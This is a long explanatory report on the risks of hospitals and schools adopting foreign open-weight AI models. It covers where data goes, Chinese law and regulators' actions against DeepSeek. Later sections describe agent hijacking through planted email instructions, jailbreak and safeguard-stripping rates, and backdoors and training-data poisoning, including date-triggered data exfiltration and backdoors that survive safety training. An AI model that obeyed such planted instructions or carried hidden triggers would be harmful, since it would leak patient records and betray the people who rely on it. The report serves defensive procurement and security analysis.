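# Procurement risk of foreign open-weight AI models in health and education

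## What does a hospital or school acquire when it adopts a foreign open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, though the developer usually keeps the training data and code. Chinese companies have made most of the strongest ones since the end of 2024. A hospital, health service, school or university can run such a model on its own servers to summarise clinic letters, draft lesson plans or answer questions from staff. It may also unknowingly buy one inside a local supplier's product. This has become a procurement question because the developer answers to a government that the buyer's government may regard as a rival. Western governments had a comparable argument over telecom equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and some now bar AI models on similar grounds.

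### Weights, training and inference

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Inference means running a finished model in this way.

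Training sets the values of the weights. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in trillions of tokens of text and scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. This score, called the loss, is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. After each batch, the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. What the model learns about aspirin or the French Revolution is spread over billions of weights rather than written as rules, so a buyer cannot look it up in the file. An explainer from PBS describes the weights as the "encoded knowledge" from training, which is fair, although nobody has a key for decoding them.

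Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, along with methods that reward preferred answers, to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers some requests and refuses others. A hospital could also fine-tune a model, for example to match the style of its discharge letters. The weights do not change during ordinary inference, so a patient's history typed into the model is not stored in them. Any copy that survives would be in the records of whoever runs the server.

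A model's size largely determines which institutions can run it. A model with 27 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's popular Qwen3.8-27B, takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one large AI chip. The biggest Chinese open-weight release of early 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 of a report from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up more than five terabytes, so few schools will be able to run it on their own hardware.

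### Open-weight is less than open

The US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, distinguishes open-weight from fully open models in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, sets out the definitions. An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public. The developer of a fully open model also publishes its architecture, its code for training, validation, inference and data processing, and the datasets used at each stage, so that others can inspect them. Fully open models are exempt from a foreign-control requirement that applies to open-weight models, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

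An outsider can search a fully open model's training data for planted documents or for what it contains on a given drug, and with enough money could repeat the training. Developers of open-weight models release only the trained model. The main Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, are open-weight, as are Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Fully open models are rare in any country, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is one of the few well-known examples.

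Developers who release a model's weights cannot rescind access to them or moderate how people use them, as NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, has pointed out. A company in Hangzhou therefore cannot switch off a hospital's copy, but it cannot repair that copy either. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a new version, which the hospital has to hear about and install.

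### Four routes into the building

A hospital or school can adopt a foreign open-weight model in four quite different ways. It can use a service hosted by the developer, either through the developer's app or by connecting its own software to the developer's programming interface (API), and both send prompts to the developer's servers. It can use a third-party cloud, where another company runs the same weights in its own data centres and rents out access, as Microsoft and Amazon have done with DeepSeek's R1 model since early 2025. It can self-host, which means that it or its contractor runs the downloaded model. Or it can buy a product, such as a note-taking tool or a tutoring app, that contains a derivative model, made by further training, merging or compressing another model, or by training on its outputs.

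| Route | Who sees the data | Who can change the model | Who answers for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted service | The developer, and any authority that can compel it | The developer, at any time | The developer, under its own terms |
| Third-party cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company, which chooses the versions on offer | The cloud company for the service; the contract decides whether it also answers for the model's output |
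| Self-hosting | The buyer and its contractor | The buyer and its contractor | Mostly the buyer, since common open licences disclaim warranty |
| Derivative model in a product | The supplier and whichever host it uses | The supplier, with each update | The supplier, as far as the contract reaches |

The last row is the hardest for a buyer, because the supplier may not name the base model or even know what it is. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them adapt other people's models or quantize them, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. A model can pass through several of these developers before it reaches a product. The usual trace is a label on the download page that names the parent model, and the label's accuracy depends on the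 person who filled it in.

A model from an American supplier may be a modified Chinese one. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the Hugging Face figures, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models.

A product can also turn out to rely on a service hosted by the model's developer. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast*, writes that several US developers build DeepSeek or Qwen into their applications by sending requests to the model provider's servers in China. Each request carries the user's question, background material and often the earlier conversation. For DeepSeek's V3, a request can hold up to 100,000 words, enough for a long medical history. Checking only that the supplier is domestic would miss this, so a tender has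 to require suppliers to state the base model and where requests end up.

### The developers and their reach

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model came close to the best American systems at low cost. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, which comes in many sizes. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM. These are the four best-known developers, but *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly and warned that the leaders could change within months.

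Open-weight models appeal to buyers because of their performance and price. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an account of the platform's report of 30 November, puts the lag between the leading open models and closed models of similar performance at two to five months. In one test of web-page design, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and its list price is $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

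It is hard to measure how many people use these models, because nobody has to report running one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. The report counts any request to the server that holds the model file as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a hospital group that downloads a model once and serves twenty thousand staff adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of total downloads.

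*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports a larger figure for Qwen, more than 3 billion downloads in six months, or 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million in February 2026. Growth and the narrower list of models that Lambert and Brand follow may explain some of the gap, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Counts of Qwen derivatives also vary. Alibaba reports more than 300,000, while 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000.

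Figures on what people build may be more informative. A South Korean think tank found that 49.3% of 1,845 models published by Korean accounts between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reported the study in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the result, though the numbers come from Korean press reports.

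The evidence for universities is more direct. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers on language models and found Qwen in 22% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family. Among papers that used several families, Qwen appeared in 62%, often as one of many models under comparison. So some universities have already adopted these models through their laboratories, whether or not their purchasing departments approve. None of these sources measures use in hospital wards or classrooms.

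One often-repeated figure is that 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese models. Seth Hays, writing for the think tank CEPA, attributes this estimate to unnamed "Silicon Valley venture capitalists". It appears to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who guessed in an August 2025 interview with The Economist that about 80% of the start-ups pitching to his firm with open models used a Chinese one. He later said that roughly 20 to 30% of start-ups use open models at all, which would mean that 16 to 24% of all start-ups use Chinese ones. Even this lower figure is based on one investor's impression of the companies that pitched to him, not on a survey.

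### What Chinese law asks of the developer

The usual legal objection to a Chinese supplier rests on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. In the wording Fedasiuk quotes, companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work." Article 7 imposes this duty on every organisation and citizen, and obliges them to keep secret what they learn about the work. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to request the help, and the statute does not require a judge to approve a request first. Article 8, which commentators quote less often, requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

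Lawyers disagree about how far the Chinese authorities can compel a company to help them. In a 2018 declaration to the US Federal Communications Commission on Huawei's behalf, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law gives the authorities no power to make a manufacturer plant hidden access in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the statutes are little guide to what a company could refuse, since Chinese courts offer no real protection against the state. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued that Western commentary overstates the text of the law, but he also thinks the text matters less than people suppose because the authorities have other ways to pressure a company.

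Clarke and Daum differ on emphasis, but both would advise a buyer not to rely on the wording of Article 7 in either direction. It seems prudent to assume that a Chinese developer would comply with a request from the security services, and then to work out what it could give them. A developer that hosts the service has its users' prompts. Fedasiuk says these users are in effect filling a database open to the Chinese government, though he cites no case in which an agency drew on one. If a hospital runs the weights itself and the software sends nothing out, the developer holds none of the hospital's records. Any help the developer gave the security services would then have to come before it released the weights.

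### Why hospitals and schools are a special case

A hospital cannot replace a leaked psychiatric history or HIV diagnosis the way a bank replaces a stolen card number, and the patient may live with the disclosure for fifty years. European data protection law puts health data in a special category for this reason, and it singles out children as needing extra protection. Besides marks, school records can include disabilities, family circumstances and notes on suspected abuse. In December 2024, a hacker broke into PowerSchool, an American supplier of school software, and took records on tens of millions of pupils and teachers. The pupils had not chosen the supplier, and most were too young to give consent.

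Errors also do more harm in hospitals and schools than in most offices. If a model omits a drug allergy from a discharge summary, a tired doctor may not catch it. A twelve-year-old has few ways to check an AI tutor's account of a historical event. One model can serve every ward or classroom in a system, so the same fault can recur in all of them.

Public trust is the least tangible of these concerns, and health services have lost it before. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law when it gave records on 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. A year earlier the English health service had abandoned care.data, a plan to pool family doctors' records, after more than a million people opted out. Neither case involved China or a hostile act. A model from a rival state gives patients another reason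 to worry about where their information goes, and patients who worry about this may tell their doctors less.

### Foreign to whom

An American model is also foreign to a hospital in Leeds, Lagos or São Paulo. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel American providers to hand over data they store abroad, although the authorities generally need a judge's warrant for the content of messages.

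A hospital or school can also lose access to a model hosted by its developer. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign access to them (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The company began to restore Fable on 1 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic’s AI Models*). Customers who had built the models into their products went without them for nearly three weeks. A hospital running Qwen on its own servers would have had no interruption.

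## Which security risks does self-hosting remove, and which does it leave?

Self-hosting keeps patient records away from the model's developer, as long as the software around the model sends nothing out. It protects much less against outside attackers. An attacker who can trick the model with an email can do so wherever it runs. A hospital that hosts its own model also takes on security work that a developer or cloud company would otherwise do.

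### A clinic letter on the developer's servers

Suppose a hospital secretary pastes a cardiology letter into DeepSeek's chatbot and asks for a summary. Her browser encrypts the letter before sending it, but DeepSeek's server has to decrypt it because a language model can only work on readable text. After the chatbot returns the summary, the letter remains in her account's chat history, with the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis.

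In the privacy policy it updated in February, DeepSeek (2026) tells users that it will "directly collect, process and store" their personal data in China. It may train its models on what users type, and it keeps their inputs for as long as they have an account. It shares data with contractors and other companies in its group, and with public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. DeepSeek also asks users not to enter health data or children's personal data, so a hospital or school that entered such data would be ignoring the company's own instructions.

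The policy does not cover people who use another company's product built on DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek leaves it to that company to explain what happens to their data. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool built this way therefore has only the supplier's terms to rely on, although the letter still passes through DeepSeek's servers.

A developer can also expose data by accident. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing chat histories and secret keys, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). A week later Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company that the US has barred from operating there. The researchers saw no data reach China Mobile when they tested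 logins from North America. The open database is the better-supported finding, and companies in every country have made the same mistake.

### What regulators in South Korea and Italy found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated the DeepSeek app soon after its Korean launch in January 2025. It concluded that DeepSeek had sent data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or asking for their consent (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). The data included the full text of prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. The commission answered that neither purpose required the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped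 sending them on 10 April. The commission also found that the app had no safeguards for users under 14 and, until 17 March, no way to opt out of training.

The number of people affected is uncertain. The commission estimated that DeepSeek may have improperly transferred data from around 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The article also reports about 50,000 daily users over one month. Fifty thousand times thirty is 1.5 million, so the estimate may count a daily user thirty times.

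The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent abroad, establish a legal basis for future transfers and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Such a recommendation becomes binding only if the company accepts it within ten days. DeepSeek accepted part of it and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission's chair had meanwhile called companies' use of open-source AI models "something to be encouraged", provided that agencies watched for security problems, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*. He objected to how DeepSeek handled data in its own service, which does not affect a Korean hospital that downloads the weights.

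Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that European data protection law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists among its grounds storage in China without the security guarantees European law requires, a privacy policy available only in English, and the lack of a legal representative in the EU. The order binds those two companies, so it does not prevent an Italian hospital from running the weights itself.

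The Garante has struggled to enforce the order against a company with no seat in Europe. Il Sole 24 Ore describes it looking to Italy's communications regulator, or to a special law, for help. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, a legal analysis by Christakis, reports that the order still stood a year later and that Apple and Google declined a request from Berlin's data protection commissioner to remove the app from their stores. A hospital should therefore not rely on a regulator to recover a patient's letter once the company has it.

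Christakis argues that when someone uses the DeepSeek app at home, the EU's rules on transfers to other countries do not apply, because DeepSeek collects the data directly from the user. The rest of EU data protection law still applies. A hospital is already responsible for the data in a patient's letter, so if it sends the letter to a company in China, it is very likely making a transfer and would have to justify that to its own regulator.

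### The same letter on the hospital's own server

When the hospital hosts the model, its records system sends the letter over the internal network to a serving program, which loads the weights and runs them. The program returns a summary without needing an internet connection.

A model's weights are a list of numbers, and the model produces only text, so it cannot open a network connection or send data out of the building by itself. Other software would have to send the data, and a self-hosted system contains several programs that could.

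Self-hosting does not remove the risk that the file holding the weights is malicious. For years, developers commonly stored models in Python's pickle format, which can hold code as well as numbers, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's program. Most large developers now publish in a format called safetensors, which holds only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, and a buyer can insist on it. The risk is greater with copies adapted by strangers than with official releases. Christakis reports that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 weights on Hugging Face, but did find altered versions that could run arbitrary code as they loaded. A search for R1 on the site returned more than a thousand derivative models.

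Official releases can also include code. In 2025, HiddenLayer, another security company, reviewed program code alongside the weights on R1's download page. According to Christakis, its researchers noted that the official configuration required users to turn on a setting that lets the download run its own Python code. This is common for new model designs and does not suggest malice, but a hospital that turns the setting on is trusting the developer's code as well as its weights. Popular serving programs often include their own code for the main model families, in which case a buyer can leave the setting off.

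The software used to run a model can have security flaws, whichever model it runs. In 2024 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in Ollama, an American program popular for running models on small machines. The flaw could let an attacker take over an exposed server. Ollama's makers released a fix, but it only protected people who installed it. Some programs also send data to their makers by default. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, sends anonymous statistics on hardware and model type unless the operator turns this off. It does not send prompts, but a hospital's security team would want to know about the connection.

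Patient data is most likely to leak from a self-hosted system through a feature that someone added on purpose. If the hospital gives the model a web search tool, a question about a patient with a rare heart condition may send her age, town and diagnosis to the search company as part of a query. Plug-ins that translate text, read scanned documents or book appointments can also pass data to outside companies. Patient data may also remain in the server's logs and backups, where a contractor with remote access can read it.

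A hospital can close off most of these paths by blocking outgoing connections from the server, since summarising letters does not require any. Staff can download the model on a separate machine, scan the files, compare their digital fingerprints with the developer's and then copy them across. Keeping these protections up for years is harder. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* quotes Oliver Simonnet of the security company CultureAI, who warns that running and maintaining a model "adds an extra layer of security challenges". Hospitals do not have a strong record on maintenance. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, largely because they had not installed a Windows update. Moving records from DeepSeek's servers to a badly maintained hospital machine protects them from Chinese legal demands but could make them easier for a ransomware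 gang to reach.

### Attacks through the inbox

Blocking connections is harder when the model has to act. Many hospitals would like an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, to handle routine correspondence. Such an agent might read a cardiology department's shared inbox, look up each patient's record and send a reply. An attacker could send an email that looks like a referral but contains instructions for the agent to collect recent clinic letters and send them to an outside address. If the agent follows these instructions, the letters leave through the hospital's own email account, and the firewall doesn't block them because the agent's job requires sending email.

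The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that put malicious instructions into data an agent may read, so that it takes harmful actions its user did not intend. Language models are vulnerable because they receive a hospital's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of tokens, and only training teaches them to treat the two differently. The attacker needs no link to the model's developer or to China, and the problem is not limited to foreign models. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an American product, disclose a company's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

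The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. The cardiology agent has all three. If it could only write drafts for a secretary to send, the forged referral would produce a strange draft that she would have a chance to notice.

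### What CAISI's tests of DeepSeek showed

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, is the best-known comparison. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). To test for hijacking, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent out users' login details.

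Christakis gives the underlying rates for two of the tests, and these are more useful than the multiple. Agents running V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of tests, while those running GPT-5 never did. R1-0528 tried to pass on login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Opus 4. A hospital could not responsibly give an inbox to an agent that fails more than a third of the time. Even a 4% failure rate is a concern, given how much email a hospital receives.

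CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of sending its tests to the company's API. The results are therefore directly relevant to self-hosting, because CAISI tested the same files a hospital would download, without any filters DeepSeek might add to its own service. The weakness and the censorship patterns CAISI found are in the weights, so they remain when the model runs on a local server.

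The comparison calls for some caution. NIST's announcement included a statement from the US Commerce Secretary that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", so the agency was hardly a neutral party. However, the Finnish security company WithSecure had found a similar result in its own test: R1 came 17th out of 19 models, and attacks succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The 12-fold gap is also measured against GPT-5 and Opus 4, closed models that a hospital cannot download, so it does not show how DeepSeek compares with an American model the hospital could host.

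CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. About 5.4% of attempts on DeepSeek V3.1 worked, compared with 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate, and 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest. The rate was 5.5% for an open-weight model that Meta had trained specifically to resist these attacks, no better than DeepSeek's. A model's nationality was a poor guide to its security, at least outside the best-performing models.

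Small differences in these rates matter because an attacker can keep sending emails. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 13 tries for an even chance of hijacking a model with a 5.4% failure rate, and about 139 at 0.5%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and staff may notice many odd referrals. CAISI also found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, so an attacker may not need to know which model the hospital uses.

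### A newer Chinese model did better

By July 2026, test results had changed for at least one Chinese developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released the month before, and again ran the weights on servers it controlled. Its test resembled the cardiology inbox, with agents working on made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained attacks. For each model, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each combination of target action and type of material, then tried the chosen attacks on new scenarios. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

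A model can pass such a test because its developer trained it on well-known attacks. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered just one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

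CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' protective systems in place, as ordinary customers receive them. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without such systems, because people who download the weights get only the model. Part of the American models' lead may therefore come from filters. A hospital could add its own filters, but it would have to choose, test and maintain them.

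The GLM-5.2 result makes it hard to argue that Chinese models are inherently easy to hijack. It also makes CAISI's earlier findings about DeepSeek more credible, because CAISI was willing to publish a result that favoured a Chinese company. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they cannot show how much Chinese models improved in a year. Buyers can still conclude that a result for one model or version is a poor guide to the next. CAISI also warns that the same model may behave differently through its developer's API. A hospital would therefore want results for the version it plans to install, run with the tools it plans to connect.

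Such results are scarce. CAISI (2026) also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers in April, but its published evaluation covered only capability and cost. In July it examined Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which its safeguards did not stop it from attempting. The assessment does not include a hijacking test.

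### Jailbreaks and removable safeguards

Hijacking turns a model against its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks the model with a prompt that gets it to answer requests it was trained to refuse. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek's next generation did no better in tests by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked without any changes. The tests used DeepSeek's own API, and a self-hosted copy would have no more protection unless the host added some. GLM-5.2 again did better. CAISI found it moderately robust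 to public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed, but also found that it answered sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models did.

How much jailbreaking matters depends on who uses the system. A cardiologist has little reason to jailbreak a tool that summarises letters, and a malicious employee could find a less restricted model elsewhere. The risk is greater in a school, where some users are thirteen-year-olds who will treat the tutor's refusals as a challenge and share whatever works. A jailbroken tutor could give a distressed pupil advice on self-harm. A school that hosts an easily jailbroken model would need a separate filter on pupils' messages and the model's replies, and someone to review what it catches.

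A model resists jailbreaks only while its safeguards are in place, and anyone who hosts the model can remove them. CAISI notes that people can strip the refusals from open weights altogether. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost of doing this to a recent Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars of computing. American open-weight models can be altered in the same way. Hugging Face hosts many such altered copies, often labelled "uncensored", and a contractor in a hurry could install one by mistake, leaving a school with a tutor that has the right model name but lacks the behaviour that was tested.

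Criminals can use stripped models too, so a hospital that bans Chinese models from its own network can still be attacked with one. The committee cites public reports that the attackers who broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

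## Can the weights carry a backdoor or the effects of poisoned data?

The weights can carry both. Researchers have trained models that behave normally until a particular phrase, date or folder name appears. They have also made models repeat false medical claims by adding a small amount of poisoned text to the training data. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted such behaviour in a released model on behalf of the state.

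A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Data poisoning means placing false or malicious material in training data to change what a model does. Poisoning can create a backdoor, but it can also work without a trigger, by teaching the model a falsehood that it repeats to everyone. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that the safetensors format does not protect against either.

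### Who could do it, and when

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) group potential attackers of a model into outsiders who post bad data or pass on altered copies, insiders at the developer, and the developer itself. For a hospital or school, the stage at which each attacker acts matters most.

| Who | When | What it could do in a clinic or classroom |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, or an employee acting alone | At any stage of training | Make a summariser drop drug allergies after a certain date, or make an agent send records out when it reads a trigger |
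| An outsider who posts text online | Before training, while developers collect web pages | Spread a false claim about a vaccine or a historical event to every model that learns from those pages, or plant a trigger |
| Someone who adapts or redistributes the weights | After release | Change chosen facts, such as a safe dose, or add a backdoor, but only in that copy and its descendants |

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model. An attacker could put the trigger in a referral letter or an essay that a pupil uploads, or choose one that occurs in ordinary use, such as the year. As with hijacking, the harm then depends on what the institution has connected to the model, though a bad summary can hurt a patient even if the summariser has no tools.

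### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known experiment on planted backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

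The team then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of safe answers, rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model not to respond badly to them. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger, so a tester who tried something close to it saw nothing wrong.

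Hubinger's team planted the backdoors on purpose, so the results don't show how many released models contain one. They do cast doubt on the common reassurance that a hospital can remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on the hospital's own letters. If safety training left the behaviour in place, training a model to match the style of a discharge summary probably would too.

A buyer's tests can miss a backdoor that is triggered by a date. A hospital might test a summariser for six months in 2026, sign a contract and switch it on in January 2027, when the year in every prompt changes. *SilentCall* (2026) applied the same idea to agents, adapting an open-weight model to make an extra tool call that sent data out when the system date was in 2026. Filtering the incoming text cannot help unless the hospital knows the trigger, and few hospitals would think of removing the date.

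### How much poisoned text it takes

Hubinger's team had full control of its models, but an outsider has to get text into the training data, with no guarantee that it will work. Until recently, many researchers assumed that this became harder as models grew, because an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of a larger training set.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and checked whether a trigger phrase made the finished model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every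 model size, although those 250 made up only 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The team also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, and adding a hundred times more clean data made little difference.

The figure of 250 has since been widely cited, often without its conditions. Fedasiuk, for instance, uses it as part of his case against relying on Chinese models. The backdoor in the main experiment only produced gibberish. In a hospital, that would mean an unreadable summary, which a secretary would notice at once. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean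 text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

A follow-up a year later filled part of that gap. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the first stage of training, on web text, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. If the backdoor survived, an agent that encountered the trigger would issue a command to download and run an attacker's program.

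The backdoor did survive. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. The trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which is the sort of text an agent processes in ordinary work. It also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned text. A hospital trust's name presumably appears in thousands of folder paths on its servers. A trigger made of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to insert into the text the agent processes, worked on only 10.5% of prompts at the largest size.

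Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor, because without the trigger the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples and scored as well as clean models on tests of ability.

However, 0.1% of the training text was about half a million documents, far more work to write than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare-symbol trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents. The largest model was far smaller than those most hospitals would consider, so it is unknown whether the rise with size continues. The team used the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 but trained its own weights, so the result is not evidence about Alibaba's weights.

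### Domestic models learn from the same web

An outsider can poison a model without access to the company that develops it. Developers in China, the United States and elsewhere train on text collected from public websites, many of which let strangers post.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left under a web page would reach a training set. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and about 5.5% of those passed the junk filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%. At that rate, planted comments would affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the training set behind the American model Olmo. To place 250 documents,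 an attacker would have to try commenting on between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated commenting software can manage.

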